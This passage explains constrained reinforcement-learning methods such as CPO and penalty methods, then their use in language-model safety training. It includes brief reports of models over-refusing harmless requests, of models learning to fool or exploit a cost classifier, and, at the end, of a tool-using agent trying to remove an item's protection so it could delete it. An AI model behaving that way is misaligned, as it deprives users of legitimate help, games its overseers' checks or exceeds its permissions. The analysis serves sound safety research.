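The Lagrangian method raises the penalty only after measuring a violation, so an agent can exceed its limit many times before λ is large enough to prevent it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, instead predicts the cost of a new policy before the agent tries it. Each update selects the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are close to the current one and have a predicted cost no higher than d.

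### Predicting the effect of an update

The prediction uses the advantage of an action, A(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. Suppose the delivery robot's path is slippery (q = 0.1) and the robot deliberately crosses the lawn on half of its deliveries. Crossing returns 15 and the path returns 9, so the average return is 12 and the advantages are +3 for crossing and −3 for the path. Cost advantages are calculated in the same way. The average cost is 0.55, and the cost advantages are +0.45 for crossing and −0.45 for the path.

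For a current policy π and a new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s,a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The same formula holds for costs. It is exact, but the program would have to run π′ to find out which states it visits. CPO therefore averages over the states that the current policy visits, for which it already has data.

CPO's cost predictions are accurate only for small policy changes. Suppose the robot turns into an alley on 10 per cent of its trips, and drives onto a lawn at the end of the alley on 10 per cent of those. If each drive onto the lawn has a cost of 1, the expected cost per trip is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 11 per cent, the predicted cost is 0.012 and the true cost is 0.0121. If it raises both to 50 per cent, the predicted cost is 0.09 and the true cost is 0.25. The prediction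 is too low because CPO calculates it from how often the robot reached the end of the alley under the old policy.

CPO therefore limits how far each update may move the policy. It measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The average divergence over the states the agent visits must not exceed δ. With δ = 0.01, a robot that crosses on 50 per cent of its deliveries can move to about 57 per cent in one update, and one that crosses on 10 per cent can move to about 14 per cent.

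Because the limit applies to an average over states, the policy can still change a lot in a state that the agent rarely visits. If the agent spends 1 per cent of its steps in a certain state and its policy changes only there, the probability of an action in that state can jump from 10 to almost 70 per cent. This matters for safety because dangerous states are often rare.

### The update and the recovery step

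Each update solves a small constrained problem, which is to maximise the predicted return over policies π subject to

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ,

where π_k is the current policy and A_C is the cost advantage. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, even this is too hard to solve exactly. CPO treats the predicted return and cost as straight-line functions of the parameters, and the divergence as a quadratic one. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, and let g and b be the gradients of return and cost, which give the rate at which each rises as the parameters change. The conditions become

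J_C(π_k) − d + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities. Geometrically, the second condition confines Δ to an ellipsoid, and the first may cut a slice off it. The solution has the form

Δ = κH⁻¹(g − νb),

where κ sets the length of the step and ν is a Lagrange multiplier, which is zero if the cost limit does not get in the way. The expression g − νb is the gradient of the penalised return J − νJ_C, so every CPO update is also an update under a penalty with coefficient ν. Unlike the Lagrangian method, CPO calculates this coefficient from scratch each time instead of adjusting the previous value, so it does not have to build up through violations.

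Suppose the robot's limit is d = 0.2 and it starts with deliberate crossings on 5 per cent of its deliveries. The first update raises this to 8 per cent, the most that δ = 0.01 allows. The second could raise it to 12 per cent, but the cost limit stops it at about 11 per cent (one delivery in nine). This is the best feasible policy, and later updates do not change it. The multiplier at this policy is 6.67, the value around which the Lagrangian method kept switching.

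If the current policy is far above the limit, there may be no policy within reach that meets it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the return and lowers the predicted cost as far as δ permits. A robot that crosses on half of its deliveries needs six recovery steps to reduce that to 11.5 per cent, and an ordinary update then brings it to one in nine (11.1 per cent). CPO shortens each step if necessary until estimates from the sampled data confirm that it meets the conditions.

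Achiam and colleagues also build in a safety margin. They train a second network to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a set number of steps, and add this probability to the cost. The agent then incurs some cost as it approaches a violation.

### Whether the bound restricts anything

The abstract of the CPO paper promises guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction at every iteration. The guarantee is an upper limit on the expected cost after an update:

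J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

ε is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the cost is a sum over roughly that many steps, and because a small change in policy can take the agent further and further from the states in the data over the same number of steps.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, √(2δ) is 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the bound is d + 1,400ε. If each step costs 0 or 1, an agent that breaks the rule at every step has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. When the robot moves from 5 to 8 per cent crossings, its expected cost at the edge of the lawn rises by 0.028. With that value of ε, the bound permits 39 violations more than the limit, although a delivery can have at most one. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in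 their experiments, which raises the multiple of ε to about 5,600 but only doubles the highest possible cost.

Shorter steps would make the bound useful but would slow training. If ε is 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. Since ε shrinks with the step, steps about 12 times shorter would reduce the excess to 1. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is certain to stay within the limit, but set it aside because its steps would be too small. The bound also assumes that the program solves the problem exactly, without the straight-line approximation or sampling error. The theorem is correct but offers no practical protection at these settings, so the case for CPO depends on experiments.

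### Barriers, projection and alternating updates

CPO has to work with the matrix H, which is expensive for large networks, and later methods mostly try to avoid this. Barrier methods add a term to the objective that penalises the agent for getting close to the limit. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), from 2020, uses a logarithm. For the robot, the objective would be

J(π) + (1/τ)·log(d − J_C(π)),

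which falls without bound as the expected cost approaches d. With τ = 10, the best expected cost is 0.185 instead of 0.2, and the robot crosses on 9.4 per cent of deliveries instead of 11.1. This solution is unique, whereas an ordinary penalty of 6.67 leaves every share of crossings tied. The drawback is that the logarithm has no value once the cost is above d, so it cannot guide a policy back.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logarithm near the limit with a straight line of slope τ that continues past it. Above the limit, the method is therefore a penalty with a fixed coefficient, and τ must be large enough. With τ = 5, the robot's best policy under this objective is to cross every time, because 5 is below the matching penalty of 6.67. The method also adds a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect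 the cost. The bonus depends on the size of the cost advantage but not its sign, so an action that raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount.

The new method was tested on four simulated walking robots with speed limits, and the results were averaged over six runs. Each cost limit was half the cost of an unconstrained agent. On all four robots, the new method's cost was between 3 and 6 per cent below the limit, and its return was the highest of the methods that met the limit. IPO had a higher return on two robots but exceeded the limit on both. On the hopping robot, the new method's return of 1,342 was barely distinguishable from the Lagrangian method's 1,307, but the Lagrangian method slightly exceeded the cost limit.

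Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that their method always has fewer cumulative violations than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without bound. This cannot be true in general, because neither method has any violations in a task where every policy satisfies the constraint.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) proposes IP3O, a method that also rewards the agent for staying below the limit d. If x is the expected cost minus d, the agent loses ηx when x is positive. When x is negative, it gains η·α(1 − exp(x/α)), which levels off at ηα so that extreme caution earns little more than moderate caution.

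This incentive changes the best policy. With η = 10 and α = 0.1, the robot does best at an expected cost of 0.16, crossing on about one delivery in fifteen and earning 9.40 instead of 9.67. With α = 0.5, it never crosses deliberately. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the method solves the original constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the right multiplier. The robot example is a counterexample, since η is 10 and the right multiplier is 6.67. Hazra and colleagues chose a different α for each of their three sets of tasks, from 0.1 to 1. At 0.1, the agent earned more in the navigation tasks but often exceeded its limit.

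Projection methods first update the policy to improve the return, ignoring the cost, and then move to the nearest policy that meets the constraint. The robot's crossing rate might rise from 10 to 14 per cent in the first step and fall to 11.1 per cent in the second. In larger problems, projection can give up more return than necessary, because the nearest policy that meets the constraint may not be the best one that does.

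Alternating methods are simpler still because they have no multiplier to tune. If the measured cost is within the limit, the program updates the policy to raise the return. Otherwise, it updates the policy to lower the cost. However, the robot's cost would keep rising above the limit and falling back below it, by an amount that depends on the size of the updates, and Yang and colleagues warn that alternating in this way can make training unstable.

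*CSPO*, the 2026 method that combines a multiplier with a squared penalty, starts by estimating the smallest change in the parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit. If the cost exceeds the limit by x and its gradient has length G, a straight-line estimate gives a step of length x/G. An excess of 0.1 needs a step of 0.05 if G is 2, but 0.2 if G is 0.5. Belouadah and colleagues weight the squared penalty so that its gradient gives a set fraction of this step. CPO's recovery step, by contrast, is always as long as δ allows, however small the excess. *CSPO* also needs no matrix H. Belouadah and colleagues report that it returns to safety faster than Lagrangian and penalty methods while keeping more of the reward, and they propose measuring recovery time separately because a final average does not reveal it.

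### Fixed coefficients in the Ant-Circle task

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO directly with fixed penalties in a task called Ant-Circle. A simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle with a radius of 10 units. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step spent more than 3 units to either side of a line through the centre, so most of the circle lies outside the safe strip. The cost limit is 10 per 500-step episode, and the measured cost includes the predicted probability of entering the unsafe area.

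Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) kept the cost close to the limit. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 1, the ant ran around the circle and accumulated very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn reward.

This is good evidence that the coefficient matters, but weak evidence that no fixed coefficient would work. The only other value they tried was 50, so they left the range between 1 and 5 unexplored. Four more coefficients, each halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, would have located the point where the behaviour changes, to within about 10 per cent. The search might have found a coefficient that works, or it might have found an abrupt switch between the two failures, which is the only result that would show that the task needs a constraint.

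The failure at 5 may be due more to how the ant learns than to which policy is best under that penalty. A fixed penalty applies from the first violation, when the ant cannot yet run and has no reward to offset it. CPO's multiplier is zero as long as the predicted cost stays below 10, so the ant can learn to run before the constraint affects it. A penalty that applied only to the excess over 10 would share this advantage, but Achiam and colleagues did not test one.

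All the methods used the same networks, the same limit on the size of an update and the same amount of data. CPO and the fixed penalties also received about the same amount of tuning. For CPO, Achiam and colleagues tried three values of a setting for estimating cost advantages and found that one led it to take unsafe steps.

The same experiments tested a Lagrangian method that limited the size of each update as CPO does. It usually met the constraint by the end of training, but in Ant-Circle its constraint cost rose sharply after about 350 updates, when the ant learned to run while the multiplier was still too low. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the agent within the constraint in two simpler tasks but could greatly reduce its return. CPO avoided both problems, which supports Achiam and colleagues' argument for recalculating the multiplier at every update.

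### CPO in Safety Gym

CPO did worse in Safety Gym, the navigation tasks with hazards on which Stooke and colleagues tested PID control. When Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced these tasks in 2019, they found that CPO often failed to stay within its limits. Achiam is also the first author of the CPO paper, so bias towards a rival method is unlikely to explain this result. Belouadah and colleagues cite the study as evidence that simpler methods can match or outperform CPO.

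Later results point the same way. *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) compares nine methods on eight tasks, four of them from Safety Gym, each with a cost limit of 25. The method it introduces, also called P2BPO, penalises cost above a threshold slightly below the limit, with a coefficient that rises and falls like a Lagrange multiplier. P3O, from the 2022 paper on penalised proximal policy optimisation, penalises only cost above the limit itself. The table gives the average reward, then the average cost, for the Safety Gym tasks.

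| Task | CPO | Lagrangian | P3O | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 24, cost 36 | 15, cost 20 | 6.2, cost 28 | 12, cost 27 |
| Car, reach goals | 32, cost 43 | 14, cost 21 | 10, cost 19 | 15, cost 22 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 8.2, cost 47 | 4.2, cost 26 | 1.1, cost 17 | 3.8, cost 24 |
| Car, press buttons | 4.6, cost 76 | 0.7, cost 41 | −1.9, cost 23 | −0.2, cost 24 |

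CPO exceeded the limit in all four tasks, by a factor of three in the last. Sampling error in the measured cost cannot explain this. For the car pressing buttons, the published confidence intervals suggest that the average cost over the 30 or so episodes in each round of training would be accurate to within about 10, and the cost was 51 over the limit. The program therefore had data showing that its policy was well over the limit, yet its updates failed to bring the cost down. This suggests that the predicted effects of the updates were inaccurate, an error the bound was meant to control.

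Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 or 100,000 steps for each update in the original experiments, while Dey and colleagues collected 30,000. The original experiments also used the predicted probability of a violation in most tasks, which gives the agent a smoother signal than occasional contact with a hazard. Either difference could have affected the accuracy of the predictions, though CPO nearly met its limits in the original experiments even without that probability.

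CPO's policies can still be useful even though they exceed the cost limit. For the point robot reaching goals, a designer could choose at random before each episode between the CPO policy and the Lagrangian policy, using CPO 31 per cent of the time. The average cost would be exactly 25, which meets the limit, and the average reward would be 17.8, compared with 15 for the best single method that met the limit. Comparing rewards only among methods that stay below 25 misses this possibility, because it excludes methods that trade reward against cost well but exceed the limit.

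In the last task, the two methods that met the limit had negative rewards. They kept the car safe by making it do almost nothing useful, as a high penalty does with the delivery robot. It is unclear whether a better policy exists within the limit of 25 or whether that limit is too strict for the task.

Dey and colleagues averaged over only three training runs, and their confidence intervals cover variation between test episodes, not between runs. They also used the same settings for each algorithm in every task, which is fair in principle but favours methods that need little tuning. They say they chose P2BPO's smoothing parameter by binary search.

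### When penalties beat constrained methods

Nangue Tasse and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Achiam and colleagues in a comparison that included CPO. They modified a Safety Gym task, in which an agent steers a point robot to goals, so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Their own agent replaced this −1 with a penalty that it learned from the range of its value estimates. They compared it with CPO, with a Lagrangian method, and with the same learning algorithm without a constraint or learned penalty, running each method 10 times.

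The three competitors earned similar, high returns and kept colliding. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often but earned less. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the lower return to the reward for moving towards the goal, which favours risky short routes.

The threshold of zero was not obviously unfair, since it was the best value the researchers found for the constrained methods and it matches the aim of colliding as rarely as possible. Changing the task so that the first collision ends the episode is more questionable. In the ordinary version, an agent can have dozens of violations in an episode and exceed a limit of 25 by 10 or more. With the change, it can exceed a limit of zero by at most 1, so a Lagrange multiplier with the same step size would rise at most a tenth as fast. If the researchers kept the settings designed for the ordinary task, the multiplier may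 have stayed too small to affect the agent's behaviour.

This cannot explain CPO's result, because CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update. An agent that cannot reach a limit of zero should take recovery steps, which ignore the reward, and so become safer but earn a lower return. Instead, it earned about as much as the unconstrained agent and remained unsafe. The most likely cause is that CPO poorly estimated how its updates would affect the cost, as in the results of Dey and colleagues.

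The altered task also suits the learned penalty. The theory behind that penalty covers only unsafe states that end the episode, a restriction that Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge. They did not try larger fixed penalties in this task, so changing −1 to −10 might have worked as well. The experiment shows that a penalty can succeed where two constrained methods fail, but it gives little evidence about whether the penalty has to be learned.

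In Thomas and colleagues' experiments with running robots, a calculated penalty also did better than constrained methods. They compared it with a Lagrangian method, another Lagrangian method that also filtered out risky actions, and Tessler and colleagues' method, but not with CPO.

The agents in this comparison differ in two ways, because the agent with the penalty also practises inside a learned model, while the constrained agents learn only from real experience. Thomas and colleagues plotted return against the total number of real violations, which depends partly on how many real steps an agent needs. If two agents both fall once per 1,000 real steps, but one needs 100,000 steps to reach a certain return and the other needs a million, the first will have fallen 100 times and the second 1,000 times, even if both use the same penalty.

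Thomas and colleagues also ran the same model-based algorithm with C set to zero, which is a better comparison for isolating the effect of the penalty. Another version restored the standard tasks' bonus for staying upright. They had removed this bonus from the other agents' rewards because it already encourages safety. Removing it makes the task a stricter test, since an agent that receives the bonus could appear safe without any constraint or penalty.

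The methods were tuned fairly evenly. The constrained methods used the tuning procedure from the paper that supplied their code, and the new method needed little tuning beyond a choice between predicting 5 and 10 steps ahead. But falling over is avoidable in these tasks, as the formula for C requires. The experiments do not test cases where a violation is sometimes unavoidable or where the owner permits a certain number of violations, and a threshold has the clearest advantage in those cases.

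The newer papers add little evidence about ordinary fixed penalties. Yang et al. compared their method with six others, but not with CPO or a fixed coefficient on the whole cost. Dey et al. and Hazra et al. included CPO and P3O, but no ordinary fixed penalty. All three groups were also testing methods they had proposed themselves. A more informative test would train agents with a range of fixed coefficients, plot their returns against their costs, and check whether a constrained method lies above that curve. It would also count the training steps spent on tuning. If drawing the curve takes seven coefficients, a constrained method has a sevenfold advantage if it works first time, but no advantage if its own settings take seven attempts.

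## Penalties and constraints in the training of language models

A language model can also be a reinforcement-learning agent. The state is the prompt, such as a user's question, and the action is the response. The model actually generates the response one word or part of a word at a time, but in training it usually receives the reward and the cost only after the full response. When a model operates software, an action can also be a tool call, such as a command to delete a file.

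A language model can face a choice like the delivery robot's. If a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, the model can give instructions that a burglar could use (like crossing the lawn), write a convincing scene without them (like taking the path), or refuse (like staying at home).

The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training also subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the language model and a reference version, usually the one it started from. This penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, but it doesn't enforce an explicit rule.

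A program can check whether a robot is on the grass, but no such direct check exists for harmful advice in a language model's response. The violation signal, a cost c(x,y) for response y to prompt x, therefore comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples or from another language model that grades the response against a written rule. Both make mistakes, so training can penalize acceptable responses or miss violations.

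In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow a list of written rules, such as not pretending to be human. People tried to trick it into breaking a particular rule and recorded whether it had. A model trained on these records estimated the probability that a response broke a rule, and the reward combined this estimate with a score for how much people liked the response. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

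In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people rate helpfulness and harm separately. One set of ratings trains a reward model and the other trains a cost model, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost within a threshold. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI returned to combining everything in a single sum, using rule-based rewards. They broke written rules into short statements about a response, for example that it contains a judgemental remark. A language model grades each statement, and the program adds a weighted sum of the grades to the reward. This lets a designer revise a rule without collecting a large new set of human judgements.

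### A fixed penalty above the threshold

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps Safe RLHF's threshold d but replaces its multiplier with a fixed coefficient λ. The model maximises its expected reward minus λ times the amount, if any, by which its expected cost exceeds d. The same kind of penalty led the robot to cross on exactly one delivery in nine.

Pandit and colleagues' main objection to multipliers is sound. Like Lu and colleagues, they point out that the guarantee covers only an average over the policies from training, and they add that averaging the parameters of a large model is not possible. They also object to the work of tuning a multiplier, but their method improves less on this point, because they chose λ by trying several values and list its dependence on the task as a limitation.

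They prove that if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, then the best policy under the penalty exceeds the threshold by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy.

The proof implicitly assumes that the feasible policy's reward is not negative. Suppose a safe reply has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, a harmful one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the threshold d is 0. For ε = 0.8, the theorem gives λ = 1.25. Always giving the harmful reply then scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which is higher than the safe reply's −1, even though its cost exceeds the threshold by 1. Adding R_max to every reward fixes this by making all rewards non-negative, and it doesn't change which policy is best because each prompt gets exactly one response. The required λ doubles to 2R_max/ε.

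Even when corrected, the theorem requires a far larger coefficient than an exact penalty needs. The robot's rewards lie between 0 and 15, so the formula requires a coefficient of 1,500 to keep the excess below 0.01, although any coefficient above 6.67 eliminates the excess.

The experiments used λ = 20. The published settings clip scores at 50, and with R_max = 50 the original theorem allows an excess of 2.5. Because the cost is a probability between 0 and 1, this bound does not exclude any possible value. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require λ = 1,000, or 2,000 under the repaired theorem. Pandit and colleagues say they use a moderate λ in practice and do not use R_max. This is reasonable, but it means the theorem's guarantee does not apply to their trained model.

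The printed thresholds, −0.4 and −0.5, are even odder, because an average of probabilities cannot be negative. If the program used these values, every policy exceeded the limit and the penalty never switched off, which makes the method an ordinary fixed penalty on the whole cost. The numbers may be left over from Safe RLHF, whose costs can be negative, or the program may have used the classifier's raw score instead of the probability.

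One of their own results fits the first reading. When they raised λ to 30, all the plotted responses fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. A penalty on the excess should not affect policies within the threshold, but large penalties also make learning harder, so the result doesn't establish that the first reading is correct.

Small batches also make the threshold less precise. The program estimates the average cost from the responses in each batch, and the settings list four responses per processor. If it averages over only those four, a single response with a cost of 1 raises the average to 0.25. With d = 0.1, a policy that breaks the rule on exactly 10 per cent of prompts is within the limit, but about a third of its batches contain a violation and trigger the penalty.

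### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for offering safety only on average when jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, call for guarantees on each response. They then state that their own objective also enforces safety only in expectation. Their average is over the responses of one policy, while the multiplier's is over many policies, but neither protects an individual user. If 5 per cent of the training prompts were jailbreaks and the limit d were 0.05, a model could meet the limit while answering every jailbreak harmfully and everything else safely.

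The theorem also concerns the cost model's scores, and no theorem about expected cost covers unsafe responses that the cost model classifies as safe. Human experts checked the trained model's responses to 1,000 prompts. The cost model had classified 898 of them as safe, and the experts judged 56 of those unsafe.

A second procedure comes closer to guaranteeing that each response stays within the threshold. The model writes several candidate responses to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest value of r − λ·max(0, c − d), which penalizes each response separately. If at least one candidate's cost c is within the threshold d and λ is large enough, the chosen response's cost exceeds d by at most ε. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

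The condition that at least one candidate be harmless matters most for the hardest prompts. If a model answers a certain jailbreak harmfully 95 per cent of the time, all ten independent candidates will be harmful about 60 per cent of the time, and the guarantee then does not apply. The word "certifiable" is therefore too strong for the trained model, though it fits the selection step better, provided that the scores are right.

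The measured improvement is still large. Pandit and colleagues varied the cost model and the training objective separately and tested each combination on the 200 prompts in the public JailbreakBench collection. Human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF's | fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
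| new | multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| new | fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

WildGuard, a safety classifier that was not used in the training, gave similar figures, from 53 per cent for the first row to 93.5 per cent for the last. With the old cost model, the fixed penalty added 10.5 points of safety. That is about twice the sampling error for 200 prompts, and a second training run might have given a different gap. The new cost model added 14 points by itself. Combining it with the fixed penalty added 34.5 points, so much of the benefit depended on having both the better signal and the penalty.

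The advantage was smaller in direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, people preferred the new model to the Safe RLHF model 54 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness. The new model did not reach the abstract's figure of about 60 per cent for both against any single competitor.

### Errors in the cost model

Safe RLHF trains its cost model on labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe and on comparisons in which people pick the more harmful of two responses. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. If two responses are both safe but one is slightly worse, the comparison raises the worse one's score, perhaps past zero, where it counts as unsafe. They calculate that this happens with as few as five responses to a prompt.

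The calculation holds the safer response's score fixed at −0.9, but the training does not. Both that response's label and the comparison push its score further down, and once it is low enough, the worse response can satisfy the comparison with a negative score. If the safer response scores −3, for instance, the same formula gives the worse response a score of about −1.1, which is on the correct side of zero. The example shows that the two signals can conflict in a network that can't move the scores freely, but not that the conflict is built into the method.

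They also tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 test examples from its own data. It marked all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A new cost model trained on the same data, using only the labels, marked 22 safe responses as unsafe and missed 8 unsafe ones. The original model's 91 per cent error rate on safe responses is strange, since it too was trained on labels of this kind. A wrong cut-off in the comparison, rather than a fault in the model, could also explain it.

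Missed violations are the more dangerous error because training can teach a model to exploit them. A miss rate of eight in 534, or 1.5 per cent, is low, but if harmful answers earn a high reward, the model can learn to produce the kind that the classifier passes. Choosing among candidates has the same weakness. If each of ten harmful candidates independently has a 1.5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 14 per cent. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that generating more candidates may stop helping when the scores contain errors. More generally, penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal violations instead of avoiding them.

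A designer can check whether a language model has learned to fool the cost model by comparing the cost model's classifications with people's. The new cost model classified as safe 786 of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's model and 898 from the model trained against it. Experts agreed on 714 and 842 of these. Both counts rose by a similar amount, whereas only the first would have risen if the language model had merely learned to fool the cost model. The same paper's plots of 120 unseen jailbreaks are weaker evidence because their scores come from the cost model used in training.

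Another approach is to penalise a choice that is easier to check than free text. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a counselling system trained to pick one of a fixed set of strategies before it responds. If human experts have labelled the client's situation as high-risk, for example because it involves self-harm, any strategy outside an approved list incurs a fixed penalty. Because a simple rule determines this penalty, the system cannot avoid it by fooling a classifier. However, the penalty trains only the program that picks strategies. The language model then learns to imitate responses written for those strategies, so its wording is not penalised, and in use it has to recognise high-risk clients without the experts' labels. Zhong and colleagues explicitly do not claim a strict safety guarantee.

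A designer who distrusts the cost model can also train the policy against a range of possible objectives. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy to do as well as possible when an opponent chooses the worst objective from a set. If the set contained several plausible cost models, the policy could not exploit an error found in only one of them, but it could still exploit an error they all shared.

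Constrained reinforcement learning is a special case in which the opponent chooses the Lagrange multiplier. For one constraint and multipliers between 0 and M, the opponent picks M whenever the cost is over the threshold and 0 whenever it is under, so the policy loses

M·max(0, J_C(π) − d).

With M = 20, this is the objective of Pandit and colleagues. A capped multiplier and a fixed penalty on the excess therefore define the same problem, but the two methods search for the solution differently.

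Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when the objective curves downwards strongly enough in the opponent's choice. In the constrained case the objective is linear in the multiplier, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the task they use to test this case. For that task they trained a language model with only 70 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of those in the other experiments. The objective fell and then levelled off, which is evidence that training settled down. But the objective can fall because responses become more helpful as well as because they become safer, so this doesn't establish that the model met its limit.

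### Refusing harmless requests

Too large a penalty makes a language model refuse requests, much as it makes a robot stay at home. Researchers call this over-refusal when the request was harmless. It can happen even with a fairly good classifier. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 more than a refusal, and the classifier gives the answer a 10 per cent probability of being unsafe and the refusal 1 per cent. With λ = 20 and the penalty switched on, the answer loses 1.8 more than the refusal, so the model refuses. The answer is worth giving only if its probability of being unsafe is less than 5 percentage points higher than the refusal's, or less than 3.3 points higher at λ = 30.

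Classifiers often give harmless text a high score because of individual words. Safe RLHF's cost model gave 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to have their character call a locksmith. It also gave 0.70 to a flat refusal to explain how to trick people into handing over government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose over-refusal, contains 250 harmless requests with alarming words and 200 harmful ones. Safe RLHF's cost model classified the trained model's responses as safe for only 18 of the harmless requests. People judged that the trained model had handled 221 of the 250 correctly, so training on this signal did not make it refuse nearly everything. A likely reason is that the cost model also classified refusals as unsafe. It rated only 14 of the responses to the 200 harmful requests as safe,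 although people approved of 179. When every possible response to a prompt has about the same cost, the penalty does not push the model toward refusing.

Pandit and colleagues' model correctly handled 225 of the harmless requests and 191 of the harmful ones. Their much more accurate classifier therefore improved safety on this test without measurably changing over-refusal.

Some over-refusal comes from the labeling rule itself. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains anything that could help with wrongdoing, whatever the user's purpose. Their annotators therefore marked as unsafe an answer telling a novelist how citizens in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance, which suggested secret codes and messages in bottles. The classifier also marked it unsafe, with a score of 0.994. This was correct under the rule, so a more accurate classifier would still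 mark the answer unsafe.

### Protecting general ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, such as mathematics. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a safety classifier's output as the reward and a constraint to protect the model's other abilities, reversing the usual roles. Bohez and colleagues made a similar swap when they minimised a robot's energy use while requiring it to maintain its speed.

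The method enforces the constraint by limiting how the weights can change, without a multiplier or a measured cost. Each layer of the network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights. If a change to the weights gives zero when multiplied by an input, the layer's output for that input stays the same. Suppose each input has two numbers and every input from ordinary tasks is a multiple of (1, 0). If safety training would change a row of weights by (3, 4), the method removes the first part and applies only (0, 4). The output for an ordinary input of (1, 0) then stays the same, while the output for an input of (0.6, 0.8) from a harmful prompt rises by 3.2.

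The program runs 1,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and code through the model and finds the directions that these inputs hardly use. It then restricts every safety update to those directions, which form the null space in the method's name.

Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough restricted step never makes the safety objective worse. This guarantee is weak because the step can be zero. In the example, the method could not change the response to a harmful prompt with the input (1, 0). The protection of other abilities is also approximate, because real inputs have at least a small component in every direction and the designer has to choose a cut-off. The trade-off between safety and ability remains, and it depends on the cut-off and the number of examples. A more generous cut-off gave safer but less able models, while using more examples gave more able but less safe ones.

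The results were good for both safety and general ability. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before further training, after Safe RLHF and after the null-space method. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response, and the last two give scores for mathematics and following instructions.

| Test | Before | Safe RLHF | Null-space method |
|---|---|---|---|
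| HarmBench (harmful) | 13.8 | 32.3 | 0.5 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful) | 3.0 | 25.0 | 0.7 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 41.9 | 38.0 | 19.5 |
| MATH (correct) | 74.8 | 44.6 | 75.1 |
| AlpacaEval (preferred) | 94.4 | 57.0 | 94.3 |

Safe RLHF made this model less safe on five of seven safety tests, and it made a Llama model less safe on all seven. The developers of both models had already trained them for safety. The reward for helpfulness may have led the models to commit as many violations as the constraint allowed, as the robot did when its steering improved. The official Safe RLHF scripts, which the researchers used, may also suit these models poorly.

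None of their seven tests of general ability contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. This is a serious gap, because the reward comes only from a safety classifier. A model could receive the full reward by refusing every prompt that looks like its safety data, and it would still keep its scores in mathematics and code.

### Agents that act through tools

A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still break rules when it uses software tools to pursue an ordinary goal. In one simulated task, an agent had to delete a list of items, some of them protected, and it tried to remove the protection from one item so that it could delete that item. The task was not a harmful request, so the agent's training to refuse such requests did not prevent the attempt.

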